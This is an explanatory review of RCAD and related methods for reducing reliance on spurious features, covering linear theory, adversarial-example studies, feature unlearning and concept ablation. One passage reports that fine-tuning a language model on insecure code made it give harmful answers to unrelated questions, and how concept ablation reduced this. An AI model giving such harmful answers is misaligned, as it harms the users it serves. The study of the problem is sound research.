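To state the conditions, let Σ̃ be the covariance matrix of all the features within a class. Write ‖Σ̃‖ for the largest variance in any direction, σ_min for the smallest, and tr Σ̃ for the sum of the features' variances. The sign ≳ means "at least some constant multiple of". The theorem requires

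β ≳ α ≳ max(γ, ‖Σ̃‖)

γ + c₀σ_min ≥ β

n ≳ (β² + log(1/δ)·‖Σ̃‖ + tr Σ̃) / (γ² · erfc(Kα/√(2σ_min))²) + log(1/δ)/ε⁴

Here n is the number of training examples, c₀ and K are constants, and erfc is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 very quickly as its argument grows. After a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), the weights satisfy

|w₁| ≥ √(1 − ε²) and ‖w₂‖ ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

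The first line requires the step α to be large compared with the noise, but a larger α shrinks the erfc term and so raises the amount of data needed. The bound on n also grows with the total variance of the noise features, so adding noise features requires more examples. Halving the permitted noise weight ε multiplies the last term by 16.

### How the proof works

The starting point is the model that standard training produces. The analysis assumes that at most a small share of its training scores, ρ/2, fall below the margin. With enough data, its error on new examples is then at most ρ, and Lemma 5.2 converts this into a minimum for the true weight:

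w₁ ≥ erfc⁻¹(2ρ) · √(2σ_min) / β

A model that used only noise would be wrong half the time, so the bound is correctly zero at ρ = 0.5. It rises as the error falls.

The proof needs this head start because the adversarial direction follows the model's own weights. Setlur and colleagues add that in an untrained classifier the direction may include more of the true feature. Entropy minimisation, a related method, also depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label, then trained them further on unlabelled digits with unrelated colours. When colour had matched the label 95% of the time, the further training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it had matched 97% of the time, the further training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. An entropy objective can therefore reinforce a bad starting model, though RCAD may not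 fail in the same way because it uses labels to choose its direction.

Lemma 5.4 shows that, under the theorem's conditions, a single update increases the true weight and shrinks the noise weights by at least a constant factor. Because the true weight has grown, the conditions still hold and the same argument applies to the next update. This repeated shrinkage explains the logarithm in the number of updates. If each update removed 10% of the noise weight, for instance, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.01 would take 39 updates.

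This argument applies to the average over the whole distribution, but training uses only a sample. The last part of the proof adapts a result from Chen's group to show that the gradient on the sample is close to the gradient on the whole distribution when n is large, and this step produces the term in 1/ε⁴.

### The linear simulation

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on 20 examples with β = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.1, γ = 2 and eight noise features, each with variance 1. They ran 100 steps of standard training, then 100 steps on the RCAD objective.

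Standard training does poorly here because it gives the noise features more combined weight than the true feature. With γ = 2, nearly all signed scores are below the margin, so minimising the loss is almost the same as maximising the average signed score. The weights that maximise it point along the average of yx. The true feature contributes about 0.5 to that average. Each noise feature contributes around 1/√20, or 0.22, by chance, and the eight together have a combined length of about 0.63. Rescaling the weights to length one gives a true weight of 0.62 and a noise weight of 0.78, for an expected accuracy of about 65%.

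In the actual simulation, standard training did not exceed 70% test accuracy, and longer training improved only training accuracy. RCAD with α = 0.7 then steadily raised the true weight to about 1, reduced the noise weights to about 0, and reached 100% test accuracy. With α = 0.01, the model relied on the noise more than it had after standard training, as in the worked example.

More data would also have solved this problem. By the same calculation, 2,000 examples would shrink the noise contribution to 0.06, and standard training would reach about 99.9%. The simulation shows that RCAD can make up for scarce data when the spurious features match the label only by chance.

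### Do these values meet the theorem's conditions?

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so nobody can check its inequalities exactly. The main condition on the step size is β ≳ α ≳ γ, but the simulation uses β = 0.5, α = 0.7 and γ = 2, which are in the reverse order. The theorem's statement would allow this if its constants were loose enough, but the proof begins with a formula that requires α ≥ γ outright. The proof also requires the average signed score at the start, βw₁, to be a large multiple of α. In the simulation, βw₁ is at most 0.5, which is less than α.

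The assumption that few scores fall below the margin doesn't hold either, because the best classifier's signed scores cluster around 0.5 and practically all of them are below a margin of 2. If K and the other constants are 1 and δ is 0.05, the analysis requires about 4 × 10²³ examples. With K = 0.1, the first term in the bound would fall to about 12, but the proof relies on K being large.

Another problem is that the proof's conditions put more than half of the signed scores beyond the margin, where the step doesn't move them. For those examples, maximising entropy just makes correct predictions less confident. Suppose β = 1, every feature has a variance of 0.04, α = γ = 0.25, and the weights are 0.8 on the true feature and 0.6 on one noise feature. The signed scores then average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 99.7% of them don't move. The average gradient is about (−0.44, 0.01),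 which lowers the true weight and raises the noise weight, the reverse of Lemma 5.4. Yet these values satisfy the theorem's inequalities for α, β and γ if c₀ is 19 and the other constants are 1.

The theorem holds only if its hidden constants rule out cases like this, and the paper doesn't give those constants. The simulation avoids the problem because its high margin lets nearly every example move, so it supports the mechanism in the worked example but doesn't test the theorem.

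Setlur and colleagues also point out that the theorem's minimum step size agrees with their image experiments, where RCAD helped only when α was above about 0.5. The agreement is only qualitative, because the same α corresponds to different distances in the two settings.

### A small network in 625 dimensions

A second synthetic experiment uses a network with one hidden layer of 128 units instead of the linear model. The classes form two crescents in a plane, so no straight line separates them well. Setlur and colleagues added 623 features of pure noise and applied the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the two true features.

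The training set had 20,000 generated examples, and the first layer of the network alone has 80,000 weights, so the network can easily fit noise. After 300 epochs, standard training classified every training example correctly but only 80.4% of new ones. ME-ADA, the competing method that keeps the original label on perturbed inputs, reached 90.9%, and RCAD reached 94.9%. The table gives the percentage of new examples classified correctly in this setting and two variations. Noise is given as its standard deviation.

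| Method | 625 features, noise 0.10 | 625 features, noise 0.75 | 1,000 features, noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| ME-ADA | 90.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| RCAD | 94.9 | 89.6 | 87.1 |

RCAD removed about three-quarters of the errors that standard training made in the first setting, and about half in the other two. Its lead over ME-ADA was 3.6 to 5.2 points, compared with at most 1.5 on the image datasets. We would expect this larger lead if RCAD works against chance noise, because this problem contains no other kind of spurious feature. But the percentages have no error bars, so it isn't clear how much they vary between runs.

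Plots of the network's decisions across the two true features provide more direct evidence. After standard training, the boundary between the classes separates the crescents poorly, but with RCAD it follows the gap between them more closely as training proceeds. The experiment extends the result beyond linear models, but it doesn't compare RCAD with simpler methods such as a penalty on large weights, which might also reduce a network's reliance on hundreds of noise features.

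### What the theory leaves out

The proof covers only linear classifiers. Setlur and colleagues suggest extending it through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as linear in its weights, but they leave this to future work. This restriction matters because a linear model applies the same weights to the original input x and the perturbed input x̃, so it can't become unsure about x̃ without changing how it scores x. A deep network can respond differently to the two, so it could become unsure about perturbed inputs alone.

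The training procedure also differs. In the theory, standard training comes first and later updates only maximise entropy, while most of the image experiments use the standard loss and the entropy term together from the start. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the entropy term has little effect in those experiments until the network fits most of its training data.

For the bird classifier, the theory's most serious omission is that spurious features can correlate with the label, as water backgrounds do with waterbirds. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear problem closer to this one. A stable feature, like the bird's body, always equals the label. A shortcut, like the water, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is ten times larger than the stable feature. The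 remaining 298 features are noise.

After standard training on 1,000 examples, their model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and noise to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which favours weights that make the smallest signed score as large as possible relative to the weights' length. They prove that such weights rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when there are few exceptions, many features and a large enough shortcut.

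This suggests that removing chance noise could also weaken a real shortcut. Without the noise, a model that relied on the shortcut would misclassify the exceptions in its training data, and the ordinary loss would push it towards the stable feature.

Puli and colleagues also prove that if there are more examples than features and every signed score is the same positive number, the model uses only the stable feature. They design losses that encourage equal scores and report that these losses reduce reliance on shortcuts in image and text tasks. RCAD's linear objective, exp(−|m − α|), also favours equal signed scores, so it might also reduce reliance on shortcuts.

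Whether the penalty shrinks the shortcut depends on the step size α. In Puli's problem, a step that is too long makes the entropy term reward reliance on the shortcut. Suppose that the weights have length one and that the margin is high enough for every example to move. With α = 1, the ideal model, which uses only the stable feature, has a signed score of 1 on every example and gets the maximum average of 1. With α = 5, the same model gets only exp(−4), or 0.02. A model with weights of about 0.41 on the shortcut and 0.91 on the stable feature gets about 0.90, because its signed score is 5 on the 90% of examples where the two features agree. The shortcut is ten times larger than the stable feature, so it contributes 4.1 to that score and the stable feature only 0.9.

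## Whether the loss gradient points at the unwanted feature

Users of RCAD never specify which feature is unwanted. The perturbation follows the loss gradient, which involves every feature that affects the prediction. In a linear model, the adversarial direction is parallel to the weight vector, so it includes wanted features as well as unwanted ones.

No gradient can always separate wanted from unwanted features, because the training data may not show which features are wanted. Suppose every waterbird in a set of pictures appears over water and every landbird over land. One person wants to sort the pictures by bird and another by habitat. Both have the same pictures with the same labels, so RCAD would train the same model for both, and that model can't ignore the background for one person and the bird for the other.

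Chance noise is different because neither person wants it. If adversarial directions consisted mainly of chance noise, users wouldn't need to name a feature. Setlur and colleagues rely on this premise, describing adversarial directions as made up of "noisy features that are spuriously correlated with the label on a few samples", but they cite a paper whose main experiment is evidence against it.

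### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In that paper, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, investigated why tiny changes to a picture can change a classifier's prediction. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

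E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst small perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

To find out how much a network can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas's group built training sets that look mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for instance, and changed it very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then added it to the new training set with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat".

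They then trained new networks on the relabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with fewer, broader labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
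| Perturbed pictures, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learnt from the visible objects would do worse than guessing, because it would call dogs cats and get nearly every test picture wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come largely from the perturbations, which means that patterns too faint for people to notice predicted the labels of pictures that neither network had trained on.

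Ilyas's group also did the reverse and removed non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the training picture. A network given standard training on the altered pictures was accurate and fairly resistant to small perturbations. When they used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

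### Fragile features are not chance noise

Chance noise can't explain these accuracies, because a pattern that matches the training labels by luck has no relation to the labels of new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues say that the features are not artefacts of overfitting to a finite sample. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, also treats the features as useful for predicting the labels of natural data, even though people can't recognise them.

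Perturbations made for one network often fool others trained on independent samples, which also suggests that the networks learnt the same real features rather than each memorising its own noise. Ilyas's group trained five types of network on pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The types that learnt most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

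The paper doesn't support the claim that adversarial directions are chance noise. If RCAD mainly made models drop the non-robust features that Ilyas's group found, accuracy on ordinary test pictures should fall, because those features are useful there. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy in Setlur's experiments, whereas RCAD raised it. Either RCAD leaves most of the useful non-robust features in place, or removing them lowers accuracy less than RCAD's other effects raise it.

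A weaker version of the premise may still be true, since an adversarial direction can contain both chance noise and useful fragile features. Ilyas's group allows for other causes of adversarial examples and cites Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that could not teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. RCAD only needs the direction to contain enough noise for the penalty to act on, which is plausible when data are scarce. In the linear simulation from the previous section, noise makes up about 62% of the direction's squared length with 20 training examples, but less than 2% with 2,000. RCAD's gains on CIFAR-100 also shrank as the training set grew.

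Setlur's group could also defend the premise by defining "spurious" as any feature that a person wouldn't accept as a reason for the label. The 2019 experiments support the premise in that sense, since nobody would call a dog a cat because of an invisible pattern. But the theorem about RCAD concerns features with no real relation to the label, so it wouldn't cover these patterns.

Repeating the relabelling experiment with RCAD's long steps could test the premise directly. Researchers would move each picture along the gradient towards a random target label, give it that label, and train a new network on the results. Accuracy well above chance by this network on ordinary pictures would show that the steps contain real features. Comparing steps from models trained on 2,000 and 50,000 pictures would show whether the proportion of noise depends on the amount of training data. Setlur and colleagues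 don't report such an experiment.

### Objections to the 2019 result

Gabriel Goh raised two objections, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss in their paper. One is that a small perturbation can shift robust features slightly towards the target label, so the new network might learn from those features. Goh estimated that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random target labels. It is less likely to explain the accuracy when a fixed rule sets the target labels, because the robust features then mostly point to the wrong label.

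Goh also objects that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature could include a robust feature, such as the shape of a bird, combined with a meaningless fragile pattern. Ilyas's group accepts this, but replies that such combinations can't explain the experiment, because the perturbation would change only the meaningless part, and a network that learnt from that part would fail on ordinary pictures.

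*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. If so, an adversarial direction might partly reflect these overlaps instead of patterns in the pictures, making it even harder to know which feature a step changes. Any such explanation also has to account for the new networks that learnt from the perturbations.

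These objections complicate the idea of a non-robust feature, but none of them shows that adversarial directions are mostly chance noise.

### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

The background in a bird picture is a real and easily visible pattern. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training often increases a model's reliance on spurious features of this kind. Earlier work had often blamed spurious features for adversarial vulnerability, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce reliance on them.

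Their explanation starts from linear regression. If an attacker can perturb the input x by at most ε, the worst squared error for a model with weights θ is

(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

The kind of limit on the attacker determines how to measure the size of the weights, ‖θ‖. Suppose a background score always equals the bird score, so a model makes the same predictions with a weight of 1 on the bird or 0.5 on each. If the limit applies to the total distance moved (an ℓ2 limit), ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector, which is 1 for the bird alone and 0.71 for the split. Adversarial training then favours using the background too, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two features.

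If the limit applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ limit), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so the split has no advantage. But if the background score is always three times the bird score, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone gives the same predictions and reduces the sum to 1/3. Adversarial training then favours relying entirely on the background.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with both kinds of limit, at five strengths each, and compared these networks with standard ones.

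One test replaced the background of each picture with one from the same class or from a random class and measured the difference in accuracy. The difference was larger than for the standard network in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9% for a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.

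On Waterbirds, the group kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap between ordinary pictures and exceptions, such as landbirds over water, than the standard network did.

Adversarially trained networks are generally less accurate, which could distort such comparisons, so the group divided each network's accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on blur and similar corruptions, which affect object and background alike. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on household objects photographed in unusual settings and from unusual angles. This suggests that they relied more on context and weren't simply worse at handling unfamiliar pictures.

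A smaller experiment shows that a spurious feature can make a model more robust. The group gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that correlated with the label, and kept that correlation in the test pictures. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack. The difference in accuracy between networks trained with the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unperturbed pictures.

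Together, these results are strong evidence that adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit increases reliance on backgrounds. The evidence for ℓ∞ limits is mixed, and all the ImageNet comparisons use only two closely related network designs.

These results undermine the assumption that an adversarial direction mainly contains the features people consider spurious, since a background can be one of the hardest features for an attacker to change. They don't show that RCAD increases reliance on backgrounds. Adversarial training rewards features that survive the perturbation because it requires the model to give a perturbed picture its original label, and RCAD doesn't require this.

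### How a step can miss a feature the model relies on

The gradient measures how much a tiny change in a feature affects the loss. The model's reliance on a feature also depends on how much the feature varies, and a feature with large values can dominate predictions even with a small weight.

Puli and colleagues' shortcut problem from the previous section illustrates the difference. Suppose a linear model gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0.1. On most examples with a positive label, the stable feature is 1 and the shortcut is 10, so each contributes 1 to the score and the model relies on them equally. With the margin loss and α = 1, the step reduces the stable feature from 1 to 0 but the shortcut only from 10 to 9.9. In the bird classifier, this corresponds to erasing the bird and leaving the water almost unchanged.

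RCAD can still help here. The score after the step is 0.99 and comes almost entirely from the water shortcut, so raising the entropy lowers the shortcut's weight. As in the earlier example, though, too long a step would make the entropy term increase that weight instead.

Tuning α on held-out data from the same source may not reveal a bad choice, because the shortcut usually gives the correct answer on that data. Someone would have to identify the shortcut first, then measure accuracy on the examples where it fails.

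### Naming a part of the input

Gu and colleagues' *Ferrari* starts from a feature that a person has chosen. They designed the method for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and one party may later ask to remove a feature.

That party marks the feature in its own data, such as the mouth in a face or a column in a table. For each example, the program adds random noise to the marked part 20 times to estimate the feature sensitivity defined in the first section, then adjusts the weights to reduce that sensitivity. After one pass through the data, the party returns the model to the others.

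Ferrari trains the model to keep its output the same on perturbed images, while RCAD trains it to be uncertain. Keeping the output the same makes sense when the perturbation covers only the background, because the bird is still visible. Low confidence would be the right target if the perturbation covered the bird and left the background unchanged.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Ferrari reduced sensitivity to the mouth from 0.96 to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.3%. Retraining with noise over every mouth reduced sensitivity to 0.07, but accuracy fell to 79.5%. Ferrari's low sensitivity is weak evidence of unlearning, because Ferrari minimises sensitivity during training.

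Gu's group also tested models that had learnt a bias. In one dataset, colour usually matched the digit in one party's pictures. In the other, the model relied on the mouth to classify faces by gender. The table shows percentage accuracy on pictures with and without the bias. The fine-tuned model had further training on unbiased data, and the retrained model learnt from an equal mix of biased and unbiased data.

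| Model | Digits, biased | Digits, unbiased | Faces, biased | Faces, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9 | 64.9 | 96.4 | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.0 | 67.2 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| Ferrari | 84.6 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Retrained | 98.4 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |

Ferrari nearly closed the accuracy gap between biased and unbiased pictures in both datasets. It came close to matching retraining on faces but fell well short on digits. This may be because its objective contains no labels, and reducing the influence of colour doesn't by itself teach a model to recognise shapes better.

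Ferrari needed less computation than any method Gu's group compared it with, and it worked about as well with 70% of the party's data. Its main drawback is that someone has to locate the feature in the examples by hand. The feature also has to occupy a part of the input that a program can perturb separately, which is realistic for a background or a table column but difficult for something like the tone of a sentence.

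Training with this objective can also make the model collapse, because a model that gives every input the same output has zero sensitivity. When the group stopped dividing the change in output by the size of the noise, the model assigned every picture to a single class.

### Naming a direction inside a language model

Some features have no fixed place in the input but may correspond to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove such directions while they fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task).

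Candidate directions come from two methods. The first fine-tunes the model normally and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which its activations changed most. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and marks the directions that represent unwanted concepts.

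The group then fine-tunes the original model with those directions removed. For a single direction v of length one, the operation replaces the activations h with

h − (v·h)v

Removing the component along v during fine-tuning prevents the model from using that direction to fit the training data, and the weight updates don't depend on it either. After fine-tuning, the model runs without this removal.

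The training data in the main experiment was code with security flaws. Ordinary fine-tuning on such code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With directions from principal component analysis, the method reduced the rate of such answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, while both still learnt to write insecure code. Removing random directions or just the largest ones worked less well, so the human selection of directions contributed to the result.

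Other experiments resemble the case of the two people with identical bird pictures. In one, a model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about a profession. The test sentences reversed this correlation. Across this and a similar set of tasks, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The training examples alone gave no reason to prefer grammar to the stereotype, so the people who selected the directions had to supply that information.

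The method failed on a task that required separating two related grammatical concepts, because the researchers couldn't find distinct directions for them. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model may represent the unwanted concept outside the removed directions, or learn a different unwanted rule. They report that interpreting the directions takes a lot of manual work and that automated interpretation is still less reliable. With principal component analysis, the method also requires a full ordinary fine-tuning run before the final one.

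### When to name the feature

The data on which a model makes errors are a good guide to whether the loss gradient can be relied on to point at the unwanted feature. If the model does much better on its training pictures than on new pictures from the same source, and data are scarce, it has probably fit chance noise. RCAD is then worth trying without specifying which feature to unlearn, and α can be tuned on held-out pictures from the same source.

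If the model does well on new pictures from the same source but fails on recognisable exceptions, such as landbirds over water, someone should identify the unwanted feature. Ferrari suits features in a known part of the input, and concept ablation suits features people can find in the model's activations. RCAD may also reduce the model's reliance on the feature, but the user would need labelled exceptions to choose α and check the result.

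If the unwanted feature matches the label in every training example, the user has to name it or collect examples in which the two differ.

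## Whether low confidence carries over to other perturbations and other data

RCAD trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on images shifted far along the loss gradient. A bird classifier will probably never encounter such images, but it will encounter blurred photographs, tampered images, and landbirds pictured over water. RCAD helps with these only if the low confidence extends to changes the model wasn't trained on, or if the model's predictions become more accurate. A model can become less confident without becoming more accurate, and some of the most encouraging results concern only confidence.

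### Confidence that fades with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so that a program could use that low confidence to reject them. Standard adversarial training requires confident, correct predictions within a small distance ε of each training picture, but attackers often succeed just beyond that distance, and they wanted to fix this weakness. They argue that a model can't meaningfully extend high confidence to unfamiliar pictures, whereas giving every label equal probability is reasonable for almost any of them.

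Their training attack changes each number in the picture by at most ε and looks for the change δ that gives the highest confidence in a wrong label:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of p(k | x + δ) ]

The usual attack minimises the probability of the correct label. Stutz et al. instead maximise the probability of a wrong label, because a wrong answer needs high confidence to get past a program that rejects low-confidence answers.

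The target for the perturbed picture is a mixture of the true label and an even split over all K labels:

target = q(δ) · (true label) + (1 − q(δ)) · (1/K for every label)

q(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With no perturbation, q is 1 and the target is the true label. At the full distance ε, q is 0 and the target is an even split across the labels. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target changes in between. The main experiments use ρ = 10. With ten labels, the target probability of the true label then falls from 1 to 0.41 at a tenth of the full distance and to 0.10 at half of it.

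Half of each training batch consists of perturbed pictures with these targets, and the other half of ordinary pictures with their usual labels. Stutz and colleagues prove that this can avoid a conflict in adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly ε apart, with different labels. Adversarial training trains the model towards both labels at both points, so even the best classifier gets the less common point wrong. With the new targets, the perturbed pictures train the model only towards an even split between the labels at the neighbouring point, so the ordinary pictures determine the label there and the best classifier gets both points right.

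After training, the model rejects any picture it classifies with confidence below a threshold. Stutz's group set the threshold so that the model keeps 99% of the clean pictures it classifies correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

### Attacks the model had not trained on

The group trained only against changes with an ℓ∞ limit (on the change to each number). They tested the models with an ℓ2 limit (on the total distance), an ℓ1 limit (on the sum of the absolute changes) and an ℓ0 limit (on how many numbers may change). They also let an attacker rewrite a three-pixel frame around the picture, or start from random noise and search for a version that the model classifies confidently.

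The table compares the method with adversarial training, which here also uses a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures and is also allowed to reject pictures. For the first six attacks, it shows the error rate in percent, after rejection, under the strongest attack found for each picture. For random noise, it shows the percentage of noise images that the model accepted.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading confidence | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading confidence |
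|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, limit 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, limit 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, limit 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Frame | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Random noise | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The model's low confidence carried over to attacks not used in training. On SVHN, it resisted most of these attacks better than the one it was trained on. Adversarial training, by contrast, gave almost no protection against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on either dataset.

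The exception is the larger ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, where fading confidence did no better than adversarial training. Distance may explain part of this. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. This is slightly less than the distance of 2 that the ℓ2 attack allows, although the ℓ2 attack can concentrate its change in a few places. Doubling the ℓ∞ limit allows a distance of 3.3. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, confidence stayed low at larger distances. Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error rate from 7.4% to 11.9% with fading confidence, and from 1.7% to 100% with adversarial training.

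A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best on each picture. When the attacks not used in training were combined this way, the model trained for low confidence had an error rate of 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result offers little security, although adversarial training did worse, with error rates of at least 99% on all three datasets.

The true rates may be higher still, because confident wrong answers exist near these models' training pictures but are hard to find. On SVHN, the new method's error rate was 5.0% under an attack with 200 steps, 22.8% under the same attack with 1,000 steps, and 39.1% under a combination of seven attacks with many restarts. For adversarial training, the same increases in effort raised the rate only from 46.2% to 49.9% and then 56.0%. A short test would therefore have made the new method look far more secure than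 it was.

### Low confidence in a wrong answer

These error rates depend on rejection. Without it, the fading-confidence model gave wrong answers on 95.0% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 61.3% for adversarial training. On SVHN the figures were 91.0% and 56.9%. Changes that people can hardly see still altered the predicted label on nearly every picture, so the model still used the features that those changes affect, but had learnt to lower its confidence when someone tampers with them.

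This is enough for a user who can pass the rejected pictures to a person. It also helps a little with natural mistakes. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the model rejected over a third of its mistakes while keeping 99% of its correct answers, which lowered its error rate from 10.1% to 6.7%. A model with ordinary training rejected only about an eighth of its mistakes at the same setting, and its error rate fell from 8.3% to 7.4%.

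Which of the two models does better depends on whether rejection is allowed, and this affects how to read their results on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of CIFAR-10 test pictures with added noise, blur and other common corruptions. After rejection, Stutz and colleagues report an average error rate of 8.5% for fading confidence, 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for adversarial training. The threshold guarantees that the model keeps nearly all the clean pictures it classifies correctly, but it could reject a much larger share of the corrupted ones. The 8.5% therefore doesn't show that the model classifies corrupted pictures better, because it may have rejected the difficult ones.

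### RCAD under attack and on corrupted pictures

Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD under attack and on CIFAR-10-C without rejecting inputs, so their figures measure accuracy. They kept the settings from their main experiments. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, the same single-step method they used for adversarial training. The table gives percent accuracy under this attack.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 2,000 pictures | CIFAR-100, all pictures | CIFAR-10 |
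|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.7 | 67.4 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2 | 73.1 | 92.9 |
| ME-ADA | 27.6 | 74.8 | 93.1 |
| RCAD | 28.1 | 74.5 | 93.0 |

On the full CIFAR-100, the attack lowered accuracy by 9.0 points for standard training and 2.8 points for RCAD. Adversarial training lost only 0.1 points but started from a lower accuracy, so RCAD was still more accurate under attack. ME-ADA did about as well as RCAD.

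This is weak evidence of robustness because the one-step attack is mild. It left Setlur's standard model with 88.3% accuracy, whereas Stutz's group used an attack with many small steps and fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on every picture. The strength of the one-step attack is also unclear. Setlur and colleagues give it as 0.05 in the ℓ1 norm, which would limit the total change across an image's 3,072 pixel values to 0.05. That should have almost no effect, so they may have meant 0.05 for each value.

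The attack also resembles RCAD's own training perturbation, since both take a single step based on the same gradient. A multi-step attack designed against RCAD could give quite different results. On MNIST, the fading-confidence model's error rate after rejection was 0.2% under the usual attack on the correct label's probability, but 7.1% under the attack that maximised confidence in a wrong label.

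The CIFAR-10-C results are more impressive. RCAD was consistently more accurate than standard training, by around 25 points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur. The models had trained only on clean pictures, so the benefit carried over to changes unrelated to a loss gradient.

However, ME-ADA made similar gains, and Setlur and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the two methods, so it is doubtful that low confidence was responsible. Although ME-ADA trains the model to classify its perturbed images correctly and RCAD trains it to give low-confidence predictions on them, both methods use images altered along the model's own gradients. Training on such images may make a network less dependent on the fine detail that noise and blur destroy.

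Noise and blur don't test reliance on backgrounds, since they affect the bird and the water behind it equally. Moayeri and colleagues' adversarially trained networks handled corruptions about as well as standard ones but tended to rely more on context. RCAD could therefore have made its gains on CIFAR-10-C without changing how much the model relies on the water.

### Maximising entropy on damaged text

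Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, directly tested whether lowering a model's confidence improves its accuracy. Their models answered questions by marking a span of words in a passage. Such models often find the right answer even when the text is too damaged for people to do so, which suggests that they use cues that people wouldn't accept as reasons.

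The group damaged the text in four ways. They deleted the function words (such as "the" and "at"), deleted the whole question, shuffled the words within each sentence, or shuffled the sentences of the passage. Deleting the function words turns a question about which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 into "NFL team represented AFC Super Bowl 50?"

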